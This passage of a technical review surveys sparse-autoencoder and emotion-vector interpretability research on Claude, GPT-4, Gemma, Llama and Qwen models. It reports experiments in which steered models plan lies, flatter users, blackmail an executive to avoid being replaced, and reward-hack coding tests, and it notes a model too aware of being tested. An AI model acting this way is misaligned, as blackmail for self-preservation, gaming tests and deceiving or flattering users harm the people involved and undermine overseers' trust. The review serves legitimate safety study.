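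The sycophancy latents include one for flattering praise. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old and well known. With the praise latent clamped to 5 times its maximum, it called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. Other latents respond to sarcastic praise and to "me too" expressions of empathy.

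Templeton and colleagues also found latents for secrecy, betrayal, manipulation and hiding one's strength while waiting for an opportunity. When they clamped the secrecy latent to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet used its reasoning scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. They also asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Sonnet normally replied that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

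The forgetting experiment is the paper's best example of a concept that a researcher might not think to label. Someone studying dishonesty would probably collect true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark did, rather than texts about people facing a dilemma. But the demonstration uses one prompt, and it doesn't show that the conflict latent is active whenever Sonnet says something false. Latents for lying could also be active because a text is *about* lying. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of such latents, since a model has to represent deception to understand stories about it.

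### Rare concepts often have no latent

Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the widest SAE. To look for a latent, they gave Sonnet a prompt with the concept's name at the end and took the five most active latents at the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically identified the concept.

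They used this procedure to study how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They chose concepts whose names were single words with few other common meanings, and counted how often the names appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. In every group, common concepts usually had latents and rare ones usually did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

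A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. That is roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and once in 12 million for the largest. If this pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude too small. Finding every concept in every layer with their methods would take far more compute than training Sonnet itself, so they considered this impractical without more efficient algorithms.

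The rule is somewhat uncertain. Simple word counts include false matches, such as the verb "lead" when counting mentions of the element. The SAE's training data also resembled Sonnet's, so the test can't distinguish concepts that were rare in the SAE's training data from concepts that Sonnet represents weakly. A dictionary can also capture a concept without having a separate latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

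Using labelled examples avoids most of this problem. Twenty sentences about an obscure borough are enough to compute a difference-in-means direction, however rarely the borough appears in ordinary text. The direction may not be a good one, but computing it doesn't require training a dictionary with millions of extra latents.

### Directions from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues compared SAE latents with directions from labelled activations on a small scale. They took seven latents that had steered Sonnet successfully and that they could find quickly with one or two example texts. From the same kind of examples, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token, using a few negative texts to control for other differences. They then added this direction, adjusting its strength by hand.

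For gender bias and agreement, the difference-in-means directions worked about as well as the latents. For the other five concepts (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latents steered the model usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that scored highest along several such directions, but could not interpret any of the directions from these texts.

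This is an advantage when labels are scarce, but the comparison favours the SAE in two ways. The latent was already known to work in all seven cases, and there was no matching set where the difference-in-means direction was known to work. One or two examples are also very few for difference-in-means, whereas an SAE has already been trained on many activations before anyone uses an example to choose a latent. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may steer as well as latents, or better, when given more examples. Wu and colleagues later tested this on 500 concepts in AXBENCH.

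The paper's more lasting argument is that training an SAE takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once. The SAE then gives millions of candidate directions, and finding a particular one may take only a prompt or two, whereas a labelled dataset has to be built separately for each concept. For a researcher who wants to study one well-defined emotion, labelling a few hundred texts will usually take fewer resources than training an SAE. An SAE becomes more worthwhile for someone who wants to examine thousands of concepts or doesn't yet know which ones matter.

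### OpenAI's TopK autoencoders

The penalty in Anthropic's SAEs has a known side effect. Suppose that only one latent is active, that its decoder direction has length 1, and that the concept's true strength is a. The SAE then minimises

(a − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The latent's value is too low by λ/2, even though the SAE has found the right direction. This effect is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs.

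In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents:

f = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = D f + c

The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, and training only has to minimise |x − x̂|². To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active after training and searched for latent values that reconstructed the activation better. These values were higher than the originals on average in ReLU SAEs, but in TopK SAEs they were higher about as often as lower. For a given number of active latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations best overall, although gated SAEs were about as good in some tests.

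TopK doesn't prevent interference between latents. In the two-dimensional example with joy at 2 and exclamation at 1, the three dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and keeping the largest still gives joy at 1.5 and no exclamation.

TopK also forces every token to use the same number of latents, although some tokens probably involve more concepts than others. JumpReLU allows the number to vary. For an input u and a positive threshold θ, it is

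J(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU leaves values above its threshold unchanged, so the function itself causes no shrinkage. The threshold is hard to train because a small change in it usually doesn't change the output, so training needs an approximate gradient. Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training. This worked as well as TopK as long as the average number of active latents did not exceed the k used in training. Above that k, it did worse unless they had trained the SAE with two values of k at once.

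The other practical problem was dead latents. A latent that is never among the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training gives it no signal for improvement. Gao and colleagues added a second task for these latents. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the 512 or so dead latents with the largest values have to rebuild e, and the full loss is

|x − x̂|² + α|e − ê|²

where ê is their attempt and α is typically 1/32. This auxiliary loss raised the cost of training by about 10 percent. They also started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Without these measures, up to 90 percent of latents died in some tests.

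With them, only 7 percent of the latents were dead in the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. That leaves about 15 million working latents, more than Anthropic's dictionary had among its 34 million. The two SAEs were trained on different models, so these counts don't show which dictionary was better, but most of Anthropic's dead latents were evidently avoidable.

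### A scaling law for width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues took GPT-4's residual activations from five sixths of the way through the model. They trained SAEs with different numbers of latents, n, and different numbers of active latents, k, and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error. With the fitted constants written out, it is approximately

L(n, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

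L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0.3 means the SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents may be active. At k = 32, the exponent of n is about −0.16, so doubling the number of latents reduces this term by about 11 percent. At k = 128, the exponent is about −0.22, and doubling reduces the term by 14 percent. The second term does not depend on n. It is about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128, which suggests that widening the dictionary would never remove the last fifth or so of the error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise, or some structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

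This floor can't be a strict limit, however, because an SAE of unlimited width could have a separate latent for every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active latent. The formula is better read as a description of the sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. An SAE with a latent for every activation would also be useless for interpretation, because it would list the activations without finding anything they have in common, so low reconstruction error cannot be the only goal.

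Among models built like GPT-4 but of different sizes, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32. Larger dictionaries also needed more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Training the 16-million-latent SAE until its error stopped improving would have taken too much compute.

### Four measures of quality

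Since low error was not enough, Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures. One asks whether known concepts can be read from single latents. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering sentiment, language identification and other tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-variable logistic probe to every latent,

p = σ(wfᵢ + b)

using the latent's value before TopK, and kept the latent that predicted the labels best. In GPT-2 small, more latents generally gave better results, while increasing k helped at first and then hurt. In GPT-4, the results improved during training, even though the SAE never saw the labels.

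This is a useful way to check a dictionary, but it doesn't compare latents with concept directions. The baseline, a probe on a single coordinate of the residual stream, is easy to beat. A fair comparison would use difference-in-means or a probe on the whole activation. Gao and colleagues also describe their measure as quite noisy and note that it assumes certain concepts are natural for the model to have.

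The second measure is how well a simple explanation predicts when a latent is active. Explanations can easily be too broad. In one earlier study, a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still received a high score. That explanation has good recall, because it covers the real activations, but poor precision, because it also predicts many that don't occur. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both, using automatically generated explanations made of short token patterns, with gaps where any token will do. On GPT-2 small, explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. The method can only describe very simple patterns, so it is of little use for evaluating latents that represent abstract concepts such as guilt. The researchers also reported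 that many of the GPT-4 latents were not clean, because a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not fit a single meaning well enough.

The third measure is the sparsity of a latent's effects. The idea is that a natural concept should affect a limited set of predictions. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed, over a stretch of 16 tokens. If v is the resulting list of N changes, they computed

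(|v₁| + |v₂| + …)² / (N(v₁² + v₂² + …))

This measure is 1 if all the changes are equally large and 1/N if only one score changes. In GPT-2 small, latents scored between 0.10 and 0.14, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 0.60, close to what random numbers would give. Removing a latent had a much narrower effect than removing a coordinate, although 10 percent of token scores is still a lot. The results got worse when k reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

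### What the reconstruction loses

The fourth measure, downstream loss, is the language model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace its residual activations. When Gao and colleagues made this replacement in GPT-4 using the 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

The same result looks much better under a more common measure, which compares the drop in performance from using the reconstruction with the drop from setting the whole residual stream to zero. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance. But a model with its residual stream set to zero can predict almost nothing, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the comparison with training compute.

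The 10 percent figure means that the SAE's reconstruction error contained information that GPT-4 was using. A difference-in-means direction or a linear probe can pick up this information because it works on the whole activation, but someone who looks only at the reconstruction will miss it. So when no latent fits a concept, the model may still represent it in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The figure doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90 percent of GPT-4's concepts. Language models improve more slowly as training compute grows, so a small loss of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in compute.

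Reconstruction error also affects experiments that change the model. If a researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction and then removes a latent, some of the change in behaviour comes from the replacement. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by adding the reconstruction error back. Researchers who don't do this need to compare their ablation results with the unedited reconstruction, not with the original model.

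### Open SAEs for Gemma and Llama

Outside researchers could not repeat most of this work because they had no access to the internal activations of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, but that model is too weak for many questions about abstract concepts. Later comparisons mostly rely on three open collections of SAEs, which cover the residual stream at every layer of some larger models. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) used all three. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a wider set from the oldest Gemma collection.

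| Collection | Models covered | Number of latents per layer in these two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google's Gemma 2 | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google's Gemma 3 | 16,000 |

Gemma Scope 2 is the newest of the three. Shu and colleagues used it for Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, before and after instruction training, and tested SAEs at two levels of sparsity. They describe these Gemma and Llama models as among the few that have public SAEs for every layer and can recognise emotions well enough to study.

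Having dictionaries for every layer is a clear improvement on the 2024 papers. Anthropic's covered only one layer of Sonnet, whereas researchers can now follow a concept through a whole model. Yan and colleagues, for example, looked at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that latents for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers but formed clearer groups in deeper ones.

However, Anthropic's widest SAE had about 2,000 times as many latents as a 16,000-latent Gemma SAE. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also applied to Gemma, the Gemma SAE would usually have a separate latent only for concepts that occur at least once in about 16,000 tokens. The exact number is unreliable because the rule comes from one layer of a different model. But it gives a reason to expect latents for broad emotions such as sadness, while narrower ones such as nostalgia may have none.

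Finding the right latent is also harder than the Golden Gate Bridge example might suggest. Yan and colleagues searched for each concept's latent by comparing the concept's name with the automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE latents. A search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News, with "wolf" among the closest neighbours. They call the quality of the descriptions a key limitation of their approach.

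Other results have weakened the 2024 optimism about SAEs. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which many latents responded to several unrelated concepts, training produced unstable sets of latents, and SAEs steered models less well than simpler methods. The latents chosen in the Sonnet experiments did steer the model as described, but these findings make it risky to generalise from seven successful latents to a dictionary of millions.

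## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet found an SAE latent for sadness but examined emotion in only one worked example. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) is a much larger Anthropic study, for which the researchers went back to averaging labelled activations. They computed a direction for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tested whether these emotion vectors affect what the model does, including whether it cheats on coding tasks or blackmails someone.

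### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labelled data. For each emotion word, from "afraid" to "worthless", it wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a rejected scholarship application or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue, thoughts and physical sensations. To check the data, they read ten stories for each of 30 emotions.

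Every topic occurs equally often with every emotion, so topics can't bias the vectors. Balancing the exclamation marks fixed the joy direction in the two-dimensional example in the same way. Stylistic habits tied to one emotion are harder to balance. In two of the five published stories for "nervous", a character wipes their palms on their jeans, and the vector probably includes some of that detail.

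The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, because the opening may not yet show the emotion. If mₑ is the mean over all 1,200 stories for emotion e, and m̄ is the mean of all 171 of these, the vector starts out as

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

This equals 170/171 times the difference in means between stories for e and stories for the other 170 emotions. Anything all the stories share therefore cancels out, including whatever distinguishes emotional stories in general from neutral ones. Each vector also depends somewhat on which other emotions are on the list.

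Readings along these vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, keeping just enough of them to explain half of the variance. They then removed these components from every vector:

v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − (u₂·v)u₂ − …

Directions along which neutral text varies a lot are unlikely to be specific to emotion, though removing them could also discard emotional information that lies along them. Sofroniew and colleagues report that removing them reduced noise between neighbouring tokens, and that their qualitative findings also hold without this step. Most of their results come from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

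None of these vectors come from SAE latents. However, according to the paper's list of contributions, Wes Gurnee's initial exploration of emotion-related "dictionary learning features", another name for SAE latents, helped inform the project's direction.

### Checks on new text

The researchers first ran the vectors over a large collection of web text and chat logs. The passages with the highest readings for each vector illustrated the corresponding emotion. They also multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into next-token scores. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

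A vocabulary detector might pass both checks, so the researchers wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. They measured the vectors' activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out, but the "loving" vector was active on all 12 messages. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to answer with empathy.

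In the most convincing check, a user says they took some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the dose increases to a dangerous level. Only the number changes, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the result.

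In another version, the user feels great because the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, and the difference appeared mainly in later layers. Since the user is cheerful, the reading must reflect how dangerous the situation is and not just the emotion the user expresses.

### Stated preferences

To test whether the vectors are related to the model's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Sonnet to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they computed Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

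The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the tokens that described it. The "blissful" readings correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" readings at −0.74. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. Fraud is hostile, so the "hostile" vector could be responding to the description while the model's low preference for fraud came from something else, such as its safety training.

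The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to the tokens of half the activities and leaving the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously had an even chance against another would now win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the Elo shift each vector caused correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between its readings and the Elo scores. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

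It is less clear why the preferences changed. The researchers steered on the words that describe an activity, so steering may have made the model process the activity as more hostile, rather than lowering its preference for the same activity. The added vector was also large, at half the average length of a residual activation. The experiments on blackmail and cheating used much weaker steering.

### Blackmail and reward hacking

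In the blackmail test, Sonnet plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail the executive in this scenario.

Reward hacking means passing a task's tests without doing the task as intended. In one coding task, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit that ordinary code can't meet. All the test lists are evenly spaced sequences, which have a formula for their sum. The model can pass by writing a function that checks a few numbers and applies the formula, but that function gives wrong answers for some other lists.

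The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5 percent as long as an average residual activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

The effect on reward hacking extends beyond the list task. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate rose from about 5 percent with the "desperate" vector at −0.1 to about 70 percent at +0.1. With the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent over the same range.

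These effects are large for such small changes to the activations, and they depend on which emotion is added. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither disturbing the activations nor making the emotion more negative is enough to increase it. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then showed few moral reservations in its reasoning.

A low blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. With "angry" steering, the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025. At higher strengths it fell because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

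The vectors' readings also tracked these behaviours when nobody steered the model. The researchers ran six variants of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The variants that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even before the model began its reply. During the list task, the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and fell after the shortcut passed the tests. Six prompts is a small sample, but these readings are useful because they come from the model's ordinary activations.

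Negative steering comes closer to showing that the model relies on the vector, but unlike ablation, it subtracts a fixed amount and can push the reading below anything the model would produce itself. The fall from 22 percent to zero therefore doesn't show that desperation caused all the original blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues also say emotion is certainly not the only cause of these behaviours.

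Steering doesn't always show in the model's text. Sonnet wrote outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat when steered away from "calm", but it could cheat in the list task with no visible sign of emotion when steered towards "desperate". Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, as an early warning of misbehaviour.

Steering towards the positive emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Sonnet more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example of the sycophancy, a user claimed that their paintings predict the future. Sonnet normally answered politely that the user was noticing coincidences, but when steered towards "loving" at strength +0.1, it called the paintings a gift.

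### The emotion of the moment

The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current text and the text the model is about to write. A high "desperate" value might suggest that Claude is in a desperate state that lasts until something changes, but the study found no evidence of such a state.

In eight prompts, the user's emotion differed from the emotion expected in the reply. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings at the colon after "Assistant". The colon readings predicted the readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply better (correlation 0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Like the commas in the sentiment study, the colon has no emotional meaning of its own but carries information that the model uses later.

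Another experiment used texts about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion became active in the later layers while the other person's stayed low. Since attention can retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens, the model can track it through a long conversation without keeping it active at every token.

The model also uses different directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. Vectors for the current speaker's emotion were similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same result, so the researchers found no emotion vectors reserved for Claude.

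In concept-finding generally, one label can correspond to several directions. A researcher who collects texts labelled "angry" will get a different vector depending on whether the speaker or the listener is angry, and mixing the two kinds of text would give a blend of the two.

### A probe for hidden emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues that begin by describing how a character feels, and varied whether the character shows it. They trained a logistic-regression probe to distinguish 15 emotions using the activations while that character was speaking. The table gives the probe's accuracy on a held-out 10 percent of the data. Random guessing would score 6.7 percent.

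| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The probe seems to detect emotions that a character never expresses, but the researchers did not trust it. On ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

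Held-out data from the same source as the training data can't rule this out. If the model that wrote the dialogues tended to use certain phrases whenever a character was secretly sad, a probe could learn those phrases, and they would appear in the held-out dialogues too. Running a probe over unrelated text is a simple way to catch this.

The model could have a lasting state even though the probe failed to find one. It could store the state nonlinearly, or in the keys and values that its attention layers keep for earlier tokens. Neither would show up as a single direction that stays active throughout a conversation.

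### Functional emotions and experience

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of a person with an emotion and driven by internal representations of that emotion. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience, and that the study does not address whether language models could have it. They also note that human emotions involve the body, usually last for some time and belong to one person, whereas the vectors apply equally to Claude, the user and characters in fiction.

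The model probably learned most of this before its training as an assistant. The researchers used the same vectors to compare the final model with the base model, the version that had only learned to predict text. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.83 between the two models on neutral questions and at 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The later training raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful" and "spiteful". This comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both models.

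### Valence and arousal in Claude and Gemma

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found both dimensions by applying PCA to the 171 vectors. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 study of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. They treated this result as a sanity check because they expected that a simple model of word meanings might produce similar structure.

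*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the geometric part of the study on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant. Hollowell used the same emotion words, topics and story prompt, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories. The last column below comes from a control that uses only Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer runs.

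| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma, input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first component | 26–27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Correlation with human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | – | 0.987 | 0.960 |

With only 45 emotions, the differences between Claude and Gemma in the two correlations could easily be chance. The emotions also grouped similarly in the two models. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters, which had an average agreement of 0.66 with Anthropic's, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical. Repeated clustering runs on the same Gemma vectors had an average agreement of 0.69 with each other, so most of the mismatch may come from the clustering method.

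Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, even though the arousal correlation matches the original almost exactly. When PCA used random sets of only 27 emotions, the median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. Before layer 27, arousal did not consistently align with the second component. These results may explain why Sun and colleagues, who also used 27 emotions, found a component for valence but none for arousal in three other models. Hollowell also cites a study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the arousal correlation peaked at about 0.2 with one set of stories and between 0.41 and 0.45 with another. The arousal axis therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of emotions and stories.

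Using the same method also matters when comparing models. Hollowell reports that Jeong's *Shared emotion geometry across small language models* (2026), which compared models with different architectures, found that differences in implementation can reduce the correlation between studies' results to 0.02 or 0.03. A replication can therefore fail because its method differs, even when the models are similar.

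### What averages of word vectors can explain

The embedding control repeats the whole method, but averages the embeddings of a story's tokens instead of residual activations. Averaging discards word order, and a token's embedding doesn't depend on context, so this control measures how much of the result comes from vocabulary alone. Vocabulary accounted for quite a lot of it. "Afraid" and "scared" were close together, similar groups of emotions appeared, and much of the valence axis was present.

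These parts of the geometry are therefore weak evidence that the model computes anything sophisticated about emotion. The same problem affects the check on web documents, because emotional passages usually contain emotional words. It also somewhat weakens the results on the 12 user messages, because a message about a dead dog can contain words associated with sadness without using the word "sad".

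The control is much less informative about the Tylenol test, where only the dose changes. It also can't explain why, in another of Anthropic's experiments, the same description of a party gets different "happy" readings depending on whether the user has just called their marriage hard or good. It doesn't test steering, so it doesn't affect the results on preferences, blackmail and reward hacking.

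Arousal is the only part of the geometry that the embeddings mostly lack. Gemma's layers appear to add it, since the correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.67. This is the strongest geometric evidence that the layers add to what is in the embeddings, but arousal is the less stable of the two axes.

### Where the readings peak

Hollowell also ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest reading for each emotion. For 53 percent of the vectors, this token was a number, punctuation, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the problem is partly due to extreme readings in general. Of the 148 top documents that contained the emotion's own word, only 9 had their peak on that word.

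The vectors still picked out text that was usually emotional around these peaks, but the peak token is a poor guide to where the emotion is. Some peaks fell on the digit in an anonymised name, next to a description of how that person felt. This could be an accident of the data, or the model could be gathering emotional information at neutral tokens, as the sentiment study found for punctuation. Hollowell did not run the ablation that would distinguish these explanations.

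The peaks also show that the 171 vectors are not 171 independent detectors. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had their highest reading on the same token of the same document. The researcher's word list determines how finely emotions are divided, much as dictionary width does for features in feature splitting. The list can have separate entries for "afraid" and "scared" even though their vectors are only about 9 degrees apart.

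### Emotion vectors in small Qwen models

Khan and colleagues tested the cleaning step with neutral text on their two small Qwen2.5 models. Their eight emotion vectors came from 7,417 labelled texts in an existing dataset, not from stories by Claude. Cleaning made the vectors better at detecting emotions but not consistently better at detecting sentiment.

Cleaning made more difference to steering. Khan and colleagues averaged the vectors for four positive emotions, subtracted the average for four negative ones, and used the result to change the models' sentiment judgements. This direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions before cleaning, and more afterwards. Random directions can evidently have substantial effects in small models, so a steering result is hard to interpret without comparing it to them.

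They also tested whether the emotion readings help classify a new kind of text. They trained classifiers on film reviews or tweets, using the eight readings and the model's own preference for "positive" over "negative", then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. These classifiers were more accurate than the uncorrected models, but not consistently more accurate than classifiers that used only the model's own preference.

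## Emotion features found with sparse autoencoders

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from labelled stories. With an SAE, researchers instead have to find the latents for fear or joy among thousands of others. Researchers working with open Gemma and Llama models have searched for them using word associations, the effect of removing each latent, and the words each latent promotes.

### Latents from word associations

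In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first collected words that people associate with 26 emotions, including nostalgia and awkwardness. (This is a different Wu from the one behind AXBENCH.) They used Small World of Words, a database in which participants see a cue word and give three words that come to mind. For each emotion, they took the words people gave in response to its name and the cues that prompted people to give that name. This gave an average of 290 words per emotion in English and 241 in Chinese.

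They ran the words through instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and encoded the residual activations with existing SAEs. For "joy", they compared its latent values with those of each associated word and kept the ten words with the highest cosine similarity. Every latent active on any of these words became part of the joy subspace. The 26 subspaces make up what they call the emotion space for that language. Their main results use layer 9 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, where replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions harmed the model least.

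Gemma's English emotion space contains 8,249 of the SAE's 16,384 latents. It is unlikely that half of a general-purpose dictionary is about emotion. The method includes a latent if it activates at all on any of about 260 words, regardless of whether it also activates on words like "table" or "invoice". Latents for nouns in general, or for words that appear outside a sentence, would therefore qualify.

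At layer 31, the English space is much smaller, with 2,437 latents, or 15 percent of the dictionary. Its overlap with the Chinese space is larger relative to chance than at layer 9. The two spaces share 5,662 latents at layer 9, compared with about 4,000 expected if they were random subsets of the dictionary. At layer 31, they share 754, about four times the 186 expected by chance. Some of this excess could come from latents that are active on nearly everything, which would end up in both spaces.

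Comparing emotional text with neutral text removes far more latents. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) found that 310 of 16,384 latents in a late layer of Gemma 3 1B were strongly active on emotional passages and almost inactive on neutral ones. The study used only eight passages of each kind, so some of these latents probably reflect quirks of those passages. Most of the signal also reflected emotional content in general. Steering with the full set gave the same output whichever emotion it came from, until Glover kept only the 50 latents that differed most from their average across experiences.

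### Predicting how people rate words

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the latents could predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They used LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, and gave it either all the latents, only those in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces, or only those in neither. The shared latents predicted the ratings about as well as all the latents, and significantly better than those in neither space. Models trained on one language also predicted ratings in the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

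The experiment had no baseline that used raw residual activations, so it can't show that the SAE made the ratings easier to predict. A linear probe on those activations might have predicted the ratings as well or better.

The latents outside both spaces are also a weak control. Layer 9 of Gemma has 5,850 of them, and by definition none activated on any of the selected emotion words. Many probably don't activate on most single words, in which case they could not predict ratings of single words, whatever they represent. A better control would apply the same procedure to words for tools or places and test whether the resulting latents predict valence worse.

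Wu and colleagues also compressed the latent values to three dimensions and found that each correlated with both valence and arousal. They trained the compression with the 26 emotion labels, so some of this structure may come from the labels.

### Steering with 45 latents for fear

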